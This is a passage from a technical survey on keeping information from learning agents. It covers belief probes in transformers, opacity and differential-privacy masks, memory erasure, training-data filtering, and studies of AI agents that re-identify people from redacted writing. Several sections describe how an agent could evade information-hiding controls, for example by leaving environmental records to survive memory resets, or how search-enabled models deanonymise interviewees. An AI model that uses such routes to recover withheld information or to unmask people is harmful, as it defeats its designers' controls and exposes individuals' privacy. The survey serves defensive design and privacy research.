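In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found beliefs about hidden states in transformers trained only to predict sequences. They generated the sequences from small processes with hidden states, so that they could calculate the correct belief after each symbol. For a process with three states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. A linear map from 64 numbers inside the trained transformer reproduced this pattern. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the map produced only a clump in the middle.

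In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained a transformer on the behaviour of two simulated agents that react to each other. The transformer stored a separate belief about each agent, and linear probes recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Storing them separately saves space: if each agent has three hidden states and the second has three possible actions, a joint belief can require 26 numbers, while two separate ones require only 10. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to those Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The same edit did not work well on every process they tried.

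Large language models can form beliefs about the state of a hidden process without being trained on that process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden processes, most of them invented for the study. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Editing the stored beliefs at the last ten positions shifted the next prediction towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not.

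The probes probably overstate how much the models had recovered. Each probe of the main model had 4,096 inputs but only 1,000 training examples, and probes did surprisingly well even on sequences from simpler processes without the long-range structure. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. Even so, a large model may be able to infer the hidden state of a particular environment without first being trained in it.

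### The lambda discrepancy

A probe needs the true value of the masked variable. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the agent's observations, actions and rewards. It compares two ways of estimating how much reward will follow an observation. The Monte Carlo method averages the total rewards that actually followed. The one-step method averages the next reward plus the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant to the future. The two methods agree if that assumption is true and can differ if it is false.

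Suppose that, in the corridor with a coloured light, a green light means the reward of 1 is behind the left door and a red light means it is behind the right door. The agent ignores the light and opens the left door two times in three. With no discounting, the estimates are as follows.

| Observation | Monte Carlo | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Red light | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
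| Doors | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The corridor looks the same after either light, so the one-step method gives both lights the corridor's value. If the agent remembered the colour along the corridor, both methods would give 2/3 after green and 1/3 after red at every step.

A parameter λ blends the methods, from one-step at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo at λ = 1. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the action values Q estimated with two settings of λ:

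Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖.

The discrepancy depends on the policy. If the agent in the corridor chose each door with equal probability, every value would be 1/2 and the discrepancy would be zero. But Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy in an environment, almost all policies do.

In a few environments, the two methods give the same value estimates under every policy. Allen and colleagues describe a task in which the agent sees two colours in turn and then chooses up or down, depending on whether the colours belong to the same family. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so both methods give every observation a value of 0. Adding one bit of memory with random contents nearly always makes the estimates differ, because the agent then sometimes has information about both colours at once.

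If estimates based on the observations alone show a discrepancy, the observations leave out something that affects reward. If the discrepancy disappears once the estimates also use the agent's memory, the memory probably contains the missing information. The test does not identify the missing variable, and it cannot detect one that has no effect on reward.

Allen and colleagues also trained recurrent agents to reduce the discrepancy. Over 30 runs, these agents earned more reward than ordinary recurrent agents in Battleship, two sizes of RockSample and a version of PacMan with short-range sensors. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agents learned to leave the map immediately for 10 points and never improved.

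### Paired games

*POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces seven simple video games, each with an observable version and a masked one. Both versions have the same rules, actions and image size, so researchers can measure the memory gap without changing the agent. The table gives the average returns for an agent with a linear recurrent unit on five of the games at their hardest level.

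| Game | Observable | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| MineSweeper | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Battleship | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CountRecall | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Navigator | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The agent did much worse with the mask only in Navigator. In Battleship and CountRecall it did better, presumably because the masked images were easier to learn from. The type of memory mattered even in the observable games, where there was nothing to remember, and two of the three recurrent networks did worse on those games than a network without memory.

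Wang and colleagues also measured which past observations affected an agent's current decision. For each earlier observation oₜ, they calculated how strongly a small change in its pixels would change the current action values:

z(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(ŝₙ, a)/∂oₜ‖₁,

where ŝₙ is the output of the agent's memory at the current step n. Dividing z(t) by its sum over all steps gives the "recall density", the share of the total influence that each observation has.

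In the observable games, the influence was spread over the whole episode, although the latest observation is enough and should have had nearly all of it. This happened even in CartPole, and even though the networks had a connection that bypassed the memory. An agent's actions can therefore depend on old observations without the agent recovering anything from them. To show recovery by comparing two histories that end in the same observation, a designer has to find that the agent's action changes in the way the masked variable requires, not just that it changes. This has to hold over many pairs of histories that differ in other respects too.

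This dependence also makes agents fragile. Wang and colleagues added random noise to only one observation in a recorded episode of CartPole, and this could change the agent's preferred action 50 steps later. This was a small demonstration on one game, but it suggests caution with tests that use artificial histories, since an agent may fail because something in the history is unfamiliar.

### How probes and edits mislead

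A probe can compute a masked variable that the agent itself never computes. If an agent's memory is a stack of ten position readings, a linear probe can find the cart's velocity by subtraction, whether or not the agent ever does so. More flexible probes can also memorise the labels they are trained on. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this in language models by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Only the probe can have learned such labels. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the arbitrary one is less convincing than one that scores 90% and 55%.

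*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which, according to standard methods, a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to pictures of people. The paper warns that probes, and even some tests that intervene on a network, can produce plausible findings on networks with random weights. The designer should therefore repeat both the probing and the edits on an untrained copy of the agent.

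A probe can also be too weak to find information that the memory holds. If an agent's memory held the two coin tosses from the earlier example, which reveal a hidden bit only when compared, a linear regression of the bit on the tosses would have an R² of 0. A probe can also miss information by reading only some of a network's layers. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a repeating pattern of two random bits followed by a third that shows whether they differ. A linear probe recovered the beliefs from all the layers together but not from the last layer alone. Some beliefs in this process give the same prediction for the next symbol, so the last layer does not have to distinguish them.

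Finally, an agent can store a variable without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit contains i + j, another k and a third i + j + k, but only the third affects the output. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, even though changing that unit has no effect on the output.

An edit may have no effect even when the agent uses the variable, because the edit may have been incomplete. When Balcells and colleagues changed a belief in the early layers of a language model, later layers sometimes restored the original prediction. The same can happen over time in an agent with memory. If the designer reverses the stored direction on the ring, the next cell the agent sees may correct it. The designer should therefore check the agent's next action, or repeat the edit at every step, as Bush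 and colleagues did to keep their agent off the short route.

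## Removing the variable from the whole history

When a test shows that the history reveals the masked variable, the designer has to fix the mask. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) reviews two decades of control theory research on keeping secrets from observers and describes two general approaches. The designer can change how the system behaves, for example by shaking the cart, or change what the observer receives.

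### Masking related variables

The obvious fix is to mask whatever the agent uses to infer the variable. For example, if a microphone reveals the cart's speed, the designer can remove the microphone without harming the task, which needs only the position readings.

The position readings themselves are harder to remove. Suppose the designer replaces the position sensor with one that reports a weighted sum of position and velocity, ap + bv. The first two rows of the observability matrix are then [a, b] and [a, 0.1a + b], and their determinant is 0.1a². Unless a is zero, the rank is 2 and two noiseless readings determine the velocity. If a is zero, the sensor reports the velocity directly. Any sensor of this kind that gives the agent information about the cart therefore also reveals its velocity. To hide the velocity, the designer would have to remove all sensor readings, and even then an agent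 that knew the starting velocity could keep track of it from its own actions.

Yin notes that secrecy in continuous systems is closely related to the unobservable subspace, the set of differences between indistinguishable states. The rank test identifies this subspace. With a velocity sensor, it includes differences in the cart's position, but no sensor of this kind makes it include differences in velocity.

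### Degrading the readings

Coarse position readings delay the recovery of a constant velocity but don't prevent it. If the sensor rounds every position down to a multiple of 10 cm, the first and last readings give the distance travelled to within 10 cm. The agent therefore knows the velocity to within 10 cm/s after one second of coasting, and to within 1 cm/s after ten seconds.

Noise drawn independently for each reading also averages out. If the designer adds a random error of 10 cm to each reading, the agent's estimate of a constant velocity is off by about 11 cm/s after ten readings, but only by 0.35 cm/s after a hundred. To keep the velocity error at 10 cm/s after a hundred readings, the designer would have to add about 2.9 m of noise to each one.

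If random pushes keep changing the velocity, the error stops falling, so the designer can compare repairs by the error that remains. The table gives the long-run errors of a Kalman filter just before each new reading. Except where the first column lists a different value, the sensor takes ten readings a second with an error of 1 cm, and each push typically changes the velocity by 1 cm/s.

| Repair | Error in velocity | Error in position |
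|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 cm/s | 0.8 cm |
| One reading per second | 3.9 cm/s | 3.3 cm |
| Error of 10 cm in each reading | 3.8 cm/s | 3.9 cm |
| Pushes of 10 cm/s | 14 cm/s | 1.7 cm |

With noisier or less frequent readings, the error in the velocity estimate less than doubles, but the error in the position estimate, which the agent needs for its task, more than quadruples. Shaking the cart harder hides the velocity much better and harms the position estimate less, but it also makes the cart harder to hold at the mark.

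A fixed error, by contrast, can hide the cart's absolute position. Suppose the designer draws an offset at the start of each episode, typically 50 cm, and adds it to every position reading. If the agent starts with no idea where the cart is, it can never determine the absolute position to better than about 50 cm from the readings alone, however many it collects. But if it touches a buffer or receives a reward at the mark, it can work out the offset. As before, a fixed error does not hide the velocity.

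To hide a constant velocity, the false signal must change the reported position as a velocity would, for example by making it drift at an unknown constant rate. The agent can then infer only the sum of the velocity and the drift from the readings. If both are typically 50 cm/s, in either direction, the velocity stays uncertain by about 35 cm/s. But the agent's uncertainty about the cart's position also grows by about 35 cm every second.

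Delaying the readings can protect a secret that is true only for a short time. *Enforcing Opacity in Discrete Event Systems via Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four locations, two of them secret. A sensor fires when the system enters the first secret location, and the system leaves the second one two steps later. If the signal is delayed by one step, it can arrive while the system is still in a secret location, but a two-step delay can make it arrive too late to show the system's current location, though it still shows where the system has been. Delay would not protect the velocity of a coasting cart, because the velocity is still the same when the reading arrives.

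Wang and colleagues provide an algorithm for designers who can accept a delay of at most one step. It switches sensors on and off, keeping as many on as possible while preserving secrecy. For a system with N states, checking secrecy may require examining on the order of 2²ᴺ cases, or about a trillion for 20 states.

The designer can also send false readings. Yin describes methods that insert fictitious events or replace real ones, and warns that they may fail if the observer knows how they work. For example, if the designer reversed the reported direction of every object on the ring of four cells, an agent that knew this would reverse it back.

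A better edit reports every object as moving clockwise from its true starting cell, so an anticlockwise object that passes through cells 1, 4, 3 and 2 appears in cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. Even an agent that knows about this edit learns nothing about the direction. It knows that the reported cell is correct at every second step and has an even chance of being wrong at the others. The edit therefore gives the agent the same information as a camera that takes a picture every second step.

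### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about people, and it shows exactly how small leaks accumulate. Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations*, give the definition. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one entry and any output r,

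ln [P(r | D) / P(r | D′)] ≤ ε.

By Bayes' rule, one output can change the odds between the two databases by a factor of at most e^ε. If a designer releases n outputs, each with independent noise and the same guarantee, the limit becomes e^(nε). *Differentially-private Continual Releases against Dynamic Databases* (2023) notes that the total privacy loss keeps increasing with the number of queries unless the designer adds a further constraint.

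The earlier visible bit that matches a hidden one 60% of the time has ε = ln 1.5, or about 0.4, for each reading. To keep the total ε at 1 over a hundred readings, the designer can allow only 0.01 per reading, so the visible bit may match the hidden one just 50.25% of the time. An agent that starts at even odds can then be at most 73% sure of the hidden bit, even after the most revealing sequence of readings. An average entropy does not provide this worst-case limit.

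A common way to achieve ε-differential privacy is to add Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the largest total change in the outputs that one entry can cause. The same method applies to the cart. Two carts that start at the same position with velocities 10 cm/s apart differ by 1 cm at the second reading, 2 cm at the third, and so on. Over ten readings the differences add up to 45 cm, so with ε = 1 the noise in each reading needs a scale of 45 cm. Over a hundred readings the required scale grows to 49.5 m, while the rail is only 10 m long.

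Protecting each reading separately can fail when the readings are related. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a server repeatedly publishes how many people are at each location. Moving one person changes two counts, so the server adds noise with scale 2/ε. But if everyone at one location always goes to a particular location next, moving someone now also changes their next location. That changes four counts, so the same noise guarantees only 2ε instead of ε. Cao and colleagues show that the privacy loss at one moment can grow with both earlier and later releases, although in some cases it levels off.

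In differential privacy, event-level privacy protects one data point, while user-level privacy protects all of a person's data over time. The difference is much like that between masking a variable in each observation and removing it from the whole history. According to *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024), most academic research has considered a single data release, while most industrial applications collect data repeatedly.

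*The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) describes a stricter model in which the guarantee must cover the entire sequence of outputs. For a running count of T bits, the binary tree mechanism does this with an error that grows only in proportion to log² T. It adds noise to the counts for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more time steps, then adds a few of these noisy counts to get each running total. With 1,024 steps, each bit affects only 11 block counts, whereas the first bit affects all 1,024 running totals.

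An agent can choose its next action based on earlier outputs. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) discusses a version of the differential privacy guarantee that must hold against adversaries that adapt in this way. Designers need this version if their agent can run experiments.

Differential privacy works well for statistics because noise large enough to hide one person barely changes a total over thousands of people. The cart has only one velocity, and every later position depends on it, so noise that hides the velocity also ruins the position readings.

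### Erasing the agent's memory

Erasing memory shortens the history without changing any reading. On the coasting cart, one second of readings is enough to estimate the velocity to about 1 cm/s, so the designer would have to erase the agent's memory after every reading. The agent would then be memoryless and swing back and forth through the mark. If the variable stays the same after an erasure, an agent with any useful amount of memory can measure it again.

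Erasure fails if the environment keeps a record, such as the fading trail on the rail. The agent may also be able to make a record itself. Suppose the tiger stays behind the same door for 100 rounds and the designer erases the agent's memory after each one. If the agent can leave an object beside the safe door, it needs to listen only in the first round.

The cart's position can store information even without objects or trails. With a sensor accurate to 1 cm, an agent can distinguish 100 stopping places 10 cm apart on a 10 m rail, enough to store 6.6 bits. After the erasure, the first reading gives the stopping place. The erasure leaves the agent's policy intact, and the policy can map each place to a meaning.

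To prevent this, the designer has to reset the environment along with the agent by moving the cart to a random position and clearing marks, files and logs. If training continues between episodes, the agent's weights also store information from earlier episodes.

### A mask that changes with the situation

Most of the repairs so far apply the same rule in every situation. A dynamic mask hides different sensors at different times, as Wang and colleagues' switching algorithm does. *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems* (Udupa, Shi and Fu, 2025) shows how to compute one with a limited budget.

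They use a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state s changes at random with known probabilities P(s′ | s) and produces observations. The probability of each observation also depends on the sensor configuration σ, which records which sensor the mask is hiding. A masking program knows the true state and picks the next configuration with probability π(σ′ | s, σ). Each choice has a cost. The secret W is whether the state at the final step T belongs to a chosen set. The program has to maximise

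H(W | O₀, …, O_T)

while keeping the expected total cost, discounted over time, within a budget c. The observer knows the model and the masking rule π, and in the experiments it also sees which sensor the program has masked.

The rule π has adjustable parameters θ. Udupa and colleagues combine the goal and the budget into one function,

L(θ, λ) = H(W | O₀, …, O_T) + λ(c − expected cost),

where λ is a penalty weight that cannot fall below zero. At each iteration they change θ in the direction that increases L. They also raise λ if the mask is over budget, or lower it if the mask is under budget.

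The hard part is finding how the entropy changes with θ. Entropy depends on the whole sequence of observations, so it is not a sum of rewards for individual steps, as most reinforcement learning methods require. Udupa and colleagues therefore define a matrix A(o) for each observation o. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability of observing o in state j and then moving to state i, where a state now includes the sensor configuration. If μ₀ lists the starting probabilities, then

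P(o₁, …, o_T) = 1ᵀ A(o_T) ⋯ A(o₁) μ₀,

where 1ᵀ adds up the entries of the result. They can differentiate this product with respect to θ. Because there are usually too many possible sequences to list, they estimate the entropy and its gradient from 1,500 simulated runs per iteration.

The small example has seven states, two of them secret, and lasts two steps. Each of four sensors monitors one state, misses 15% of visits and never gives a false alarm. The program can mask one sensor at a time. Masking costs 10 for three of the sensors and 30 for the fourth. The cost is halved if the program masked the same sensor at the previous step.

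The observer starts with 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the secret. Without masking, the observations reduce this to 0.09 bits. With a budget of 20, the computed mask leaves 0.66 bits, so any observer must guess wrong at least 17% of the time. With a budget of 60, it leaves 0.71 bits, and the error rate is at least 19%. Tripling the budget therefore adds little uncertainty, and the mask uses only about 43 of the 60 available.

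The larger test uses a robot in a pharmaceutical laboratory, modeled as a 6 × 6 grid. The robot starts in one of two cells and heads for one of three labs, and the secret is whether it is in a lab after ten steps. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Four sensors each cover several cells. The observer starts with 0.90 bits of uncertainty. Udupa and colleagues compared their mask with no masking and with a simple rule that masks the sensor covering a lab whenever the robot might enter that lab on the next step. The table shows the remaining uncertainty.

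| Mask | Sensors detect 85% of visits | Sensors detect 75% of visits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 bits | 0.18 bits | 0 |
| Simple rule near labs | 0.18 bits | 0.21 bits | 14–15 |
| Computed, budget 35 | 0.53 bits | 0.59 bits | 34 |
| Computed, budget 70 | 0.65 bits | 0.65 bits | 61–70 |

The simple rule prevents almost none of the leakage. By the time the robot is next to a lab, earlier readings have probably revealed where it is going, and the observer can see that the program has started masking that lab's sensor. With the more reliable sensors, the computed mask with the larger budget prevents about two-thirds of the leakage, but a quarter of a bit still leaks.

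The computed mask sometimes hides a sensor that could not have detected the robot. In one run, the robot walks to a lab that no sensor covers, and for most of the walk the program masks a sensor in a different part of the building. If that sensor were active and detected nothing, the observer would know the robot was not there. With the sensor masked, the observer cannot tell whether the robot is in that area or somewhere without sensors. A designer choosing which inputs to hide therefore also has to consider what the absence of a signal reveals.

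### Changing how the system behaves

A designer who controls the system but not the observer's sensors can protect the secret through the system's actions. Shi and colleagues use nearly the same method as Udupa and colleagues to find a policy that maximises the observer's uncertainty while earning at least a given reward. The observer knows the policy but does not see the actions.

They first show that memory can help the side keeping the secret. In their example, an agent can stay where it is or move at random to one of two places, where it then remains. One of these places is secret. A sensor at each place reports the agent's presence half the time, and the observer watches for two steps after the start.

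If the agent moves immediately, the sensor has two chances to detect it, but only one if the agent waits one step before moving. Waiting leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty. A memoryless agent cannot follow this plan, because it has to move with the same probability each time it is at the start. It can leave at most about 0.41 bits.

In a grid world with five sensors, the method found a policy that left the observer with 0.89 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about whether the robot ended in a secret cell. The robot earned 0.31, just above the required 0.3. When the secret was which of three cells the robot had started from, only 1.01 of the original 1.58 bits of uncertainty remained, because the robot had to pass some sensors to reach its goal.

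In another test, on a small network of seven locations, the observer wrongly guessed the robot's progress through a secret task 38% of the time when the robot planned around what the observer could see. The observer was wrong only about 20% of the time when the robot was instead rewarded just for varying its actions.

### What the guarantees assume

Shi's and Udupa's results both depend on a known model. If the real system moves differently from the model, or the agent has a sensor that the model omits, the calculated uncertainty may be too high. Yin lists this reliance on models as an open problem, since large systems often have no accurate model and an observer may learn from recorded data instead. Most of this work also assumes a passive observer, which excludes an agent that can push the object on the ring or drive the cart into a buffer.

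The designer also has to specify which information the mask should hide. A mask that hides whether the robot is in a lab may still reveal where it started, and hiding its final location does not hide the places it visited on the way.

Finally, the calculation covers a fixed number of steps, so a mask designed for ten steps gives no guarantee about the eleventh. A clue too weak to matter over ten readings may reveal the variable over sixty. Yin describes a stricter property, infinite-step opacity, under which the observer can never become certain that the system was in a secret state at a particular moment. Like the older definition of opacity, it still allows the observer to make a confident guess.

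Stronger guarantees are harder to check. According to Yin, deciding whether a system with finitely many states ever makes the observer certain of the secret is already PSPACE-hard in general. If the designer requires the probability of the secret to stay below some threshold for every possible history, the problem is often undecidable, because the observer can have infinitely many beliefs. The average entropy that Shi and Udupa use is easier to estimate but doesn't limit the probability of the secret for each history.

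### The cost to the task

If the history contains no information about a variable, the agent has to behave the same way whatever the variable's value, so it loses whatever it could have gained by adapting to that value. On the ring of four cells, an agent that must intercept the object succeeds every time if it knows the direction and half the time if it does not. Any mask that let the agent do better than chance would leak information about the direction.

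The cart's task depends on velocity less directly. If the agent knows the cart's position with a typical error e at two moments t seconds apart, its estimate of the distance travelled is typically off by at most 2e, and its estimate of the average velocity by at most 2e/t. For example, if it can locate the cart to within 2 cm at the start and end of one second, it knows the average velocity to within 4 cm/s. So a designer who wants the agent to stop the cart accurately cannot also hide from it how fast the cart has been moving.

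In most cases, hiding the variable means giving up some reward. In Shi and colleagues' network, one destination gave 1 point per visit and another gave 0.1. The agent chose the 0.1-point destination to keep the variable hidden.

A designer can sometimes avoid the loss by giving the variable to a separate controller. On the cart, a controller with its own velocity sensor could do the braking, while the agent only sent a command to go to the mark and received a signal on arrival. If the agent knew the distance, it could still work out the average speed from the time the signal took to arrive. The designer could prevent this by sending the signal after a fixed delay, but then the agent would wait as long for a short trip as for the longest one.

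## Withholding information from language models

A language model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). When the model acts as an agent, its history is its context, which is all the text and images it can currently read. The model starts with much more prior knowledge than an agent just beginning to train on the cart. A designer therefore has to keep H(M | history, K) high even though K includes a large share of what people have published.

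Suppose a company wants to hide a customer's location from a language model, so it deletes the name of the city from the customer's messages. One message still mentions that the customer can see the Eiffel Tower from the kitchen. The model can infer the city because its training data included the fact that the tower is in Paris. Even if the developer had left that fact out of the training data, a model with web search could look it up. The designer therefore has to check the prompt, the training data and everything the model's tools can reach.

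### Removing a fact from the prompt

Telling a model to ignore a fact leaves the fact in its history. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models that played a character in a scene, using prompts that included events the character could not have noticed. The models often used those events anyway. One remedy was to ask the model to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This worked only when the list was right, and six models wrongly listed speech as audible to the character in 39% to 93% of cases where it was not.

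Editing the prompt worked much better. Replacing each hidden event with the part the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away," reduced the net use of forbidden facts across the open-weight models from 60.7 percentage points to zero. The use of permitted facts hardly changed. Deleting the whole event also stopped the use of forbidden facts, but the character then mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the event was replaced.

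The edit could work this well because a model's training data would not include what Alex put away. It would not work for facts about the Eiffel Tower, which a model would already have learned in training.

### Removing a fact from the training data

A developer can filter a topic out of a language model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for material related to biological threats. A list of blocked terms flags documents, and a small classifier then checks them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

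Training a finished model to refuse questions is less effective than filtering its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports the argument that refusal training often leaves the knowledge in the model. But filters also miss things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that researchers got basic French out of an early language model whose training data seemed to contain none. The paper also says that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that judges whole documents has to discard good text to remove them.

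A filter can also remove every statement of a fact but leave the evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could infer a fact that no training example stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a known city and one of five cities identified only by a number, such as "City 50337". One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually shows which is right. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

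The model then had to name the city each number stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. Averaged over ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. It could also answer questions that depended on the city, for example by choosing a typical food of the right country over foods from neighbouring ones.

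Another task shows that training can add up very weak clues, like the visible bit that matched a hidden one 60% of the time. The models were trained on individual tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Comparing the probabilities that the trained models gave to "0.8" revealed which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

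When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both the cities and the coins. This is only weak evidence that prompts are safer than training data, because the prompts contained far fewer examples, the researchers did not let the model reason in writing, and GPT-4 did better in their early tests.

They also found inference from training data unreliable, especially for complicated facts, and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so this judgement may not hold for later models. A follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), found that models can also use facts from training to explain later observations.

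If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train the missing knowledge back in. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, studied this with medical knowledge and found that filtering the training data resisted retraining better than "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Filtering worked better still when, during the original training, they also trained the model to predict medical text badly. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. Filtering alone may not last, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little further training could reverse it in the models it studied.

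None of this helps if the model can search for what it was never taught, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

### Re-identifying people from what they write

Search matters most for facts about individuals, because ordinary details can narrow down who someone is. Singling out one of about 340 million Americans takes about 28 bits. A US postal code provides about 15 bits, if all of the roughly 40,000 codes are equally common. A date of birth within an 80-year range provides another 15 and gender provides 1, so the three details together can provide about 31 bits. An older study by Sweeney found that this combination was unique for 87% of the US population.

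*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from their ordinary writing. The researchers used 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an agent with web search a description of each user based on that user's posts. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, and gave no answer in 86.

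The 67% rate is higher than the agent would achieve on typical anonymous accounts. People who link a forum account to their real name probably write more openly about themselves, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles were much easier to identify than most. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of users in two smaller sets of Reddit users.

They also measured what language models add to older methods, by matching Hacker News accounts to a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles. With at most 1% of matches allowed to be wrong, a method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings found 0.1% of the users, while language models found 45.1%. On the harder task of linking accounts from different film communities on Reddit, language models found only 2.8% under the same limit, perhaps because many of the posts contain too little information to tell users apart.

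Each attempt with the searching agent cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make the work cheaper. Anonymity that depends on searches being laborious is therefore no safer than a mask that depends on hardware being slow.

Language models have also identified people from redacted interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work, then used models with search tools to look for the publications. Li checked by hand the seven matches that the models rated "very high" confidence and accepted six. The seventh project was probably still under review, so that interviewee may become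 identifiable when the paper appears.

Li matched six interviews, which is a quarter of those Li tried but under 5% of the 125. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of these to be right. In both studies, the researchers compared the interviews with public records but did not have the interviewees confirm the matches.

Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The redaction removed some details but left descriptions of research projects, which are often unique. The release shows that removing direct identifiers masks each observation separately, so the remaining details can still identify the speaker when combined.

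### What redaction leaves behind

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured how much a reader can still infer from a text after redaction. They collected 514 texts, mostly company and government emails, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. These include facts that the texts only imply, for example that a person who attended a meeting at a company works there. Security policies determined which facts were sensitive. After a model redacted each text, another model judged which facts a reader could still infer.

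One study compared deleting sensitive words with having a model rewrite the text once or twice. The table gives its results for two of the eleven models tested.

| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deleting words | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5, rewriting once | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5, rewriting twice | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, deleting words | 41.8% | 75.8% |
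| GPT-5-mini, rewriting once | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, rewriting twice | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The models removed at most 80.9% of the sensitive facts, and removing that many also destroyed most of the harmless ones. Deleting words removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model.

If a program removed facts at random, its two scores would always add up to 100%. For example, if it removed 70% of the sensitive facts, it would keep 30% of the harmless ones. In the table, the two scores add up to between 118% and 123%. Rewriting therefore mostly removed more of everything and was only slightly better than deletion at picking out what was sensitive.

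The judging model missed only 1.45% of the facts that were present, and wrongly judged only 2.62% of the facts whose evidence Jeon and colleagues had removed to be present. But it worked from the text alone, so an agent with web search might recover more of the removed facts.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested redaction against agents that could search. They started with 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which a searching agent had already identified the speaker or a small group that included the speaker. They anonymised these interviews in several ways, then had three models try again to identify the speakers. They measured how useful the anonymised interviews remained by how often a judge could still connect facts about a speaker's background with what the speaker had said. The ranges below cover the three attacking models and different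 versions of AURA, the method the paper introduces.

| Method | Speakers re-identified, of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8–14 | 72.7% |
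| AURA, attributes chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA first uses a model that can search to find details that could identify a particular speaker. It adds these to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, then rewrites only the passages that reveal any of them. With the standard list alone, it protected speakers about as well as the earlier anonymiser. Most of the privacy gain therefore came from choosing what to hide, and a designer cannot choose well without knowing what an attacker can look up.

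The last row uses differential privacy. With ε = 10, a single token can change the odds by a factor of up to 22,000, so the formal protection is very weak. The text was still useless because, as on the cart, noise strong enough to hide one piece of information also ruined the rest.

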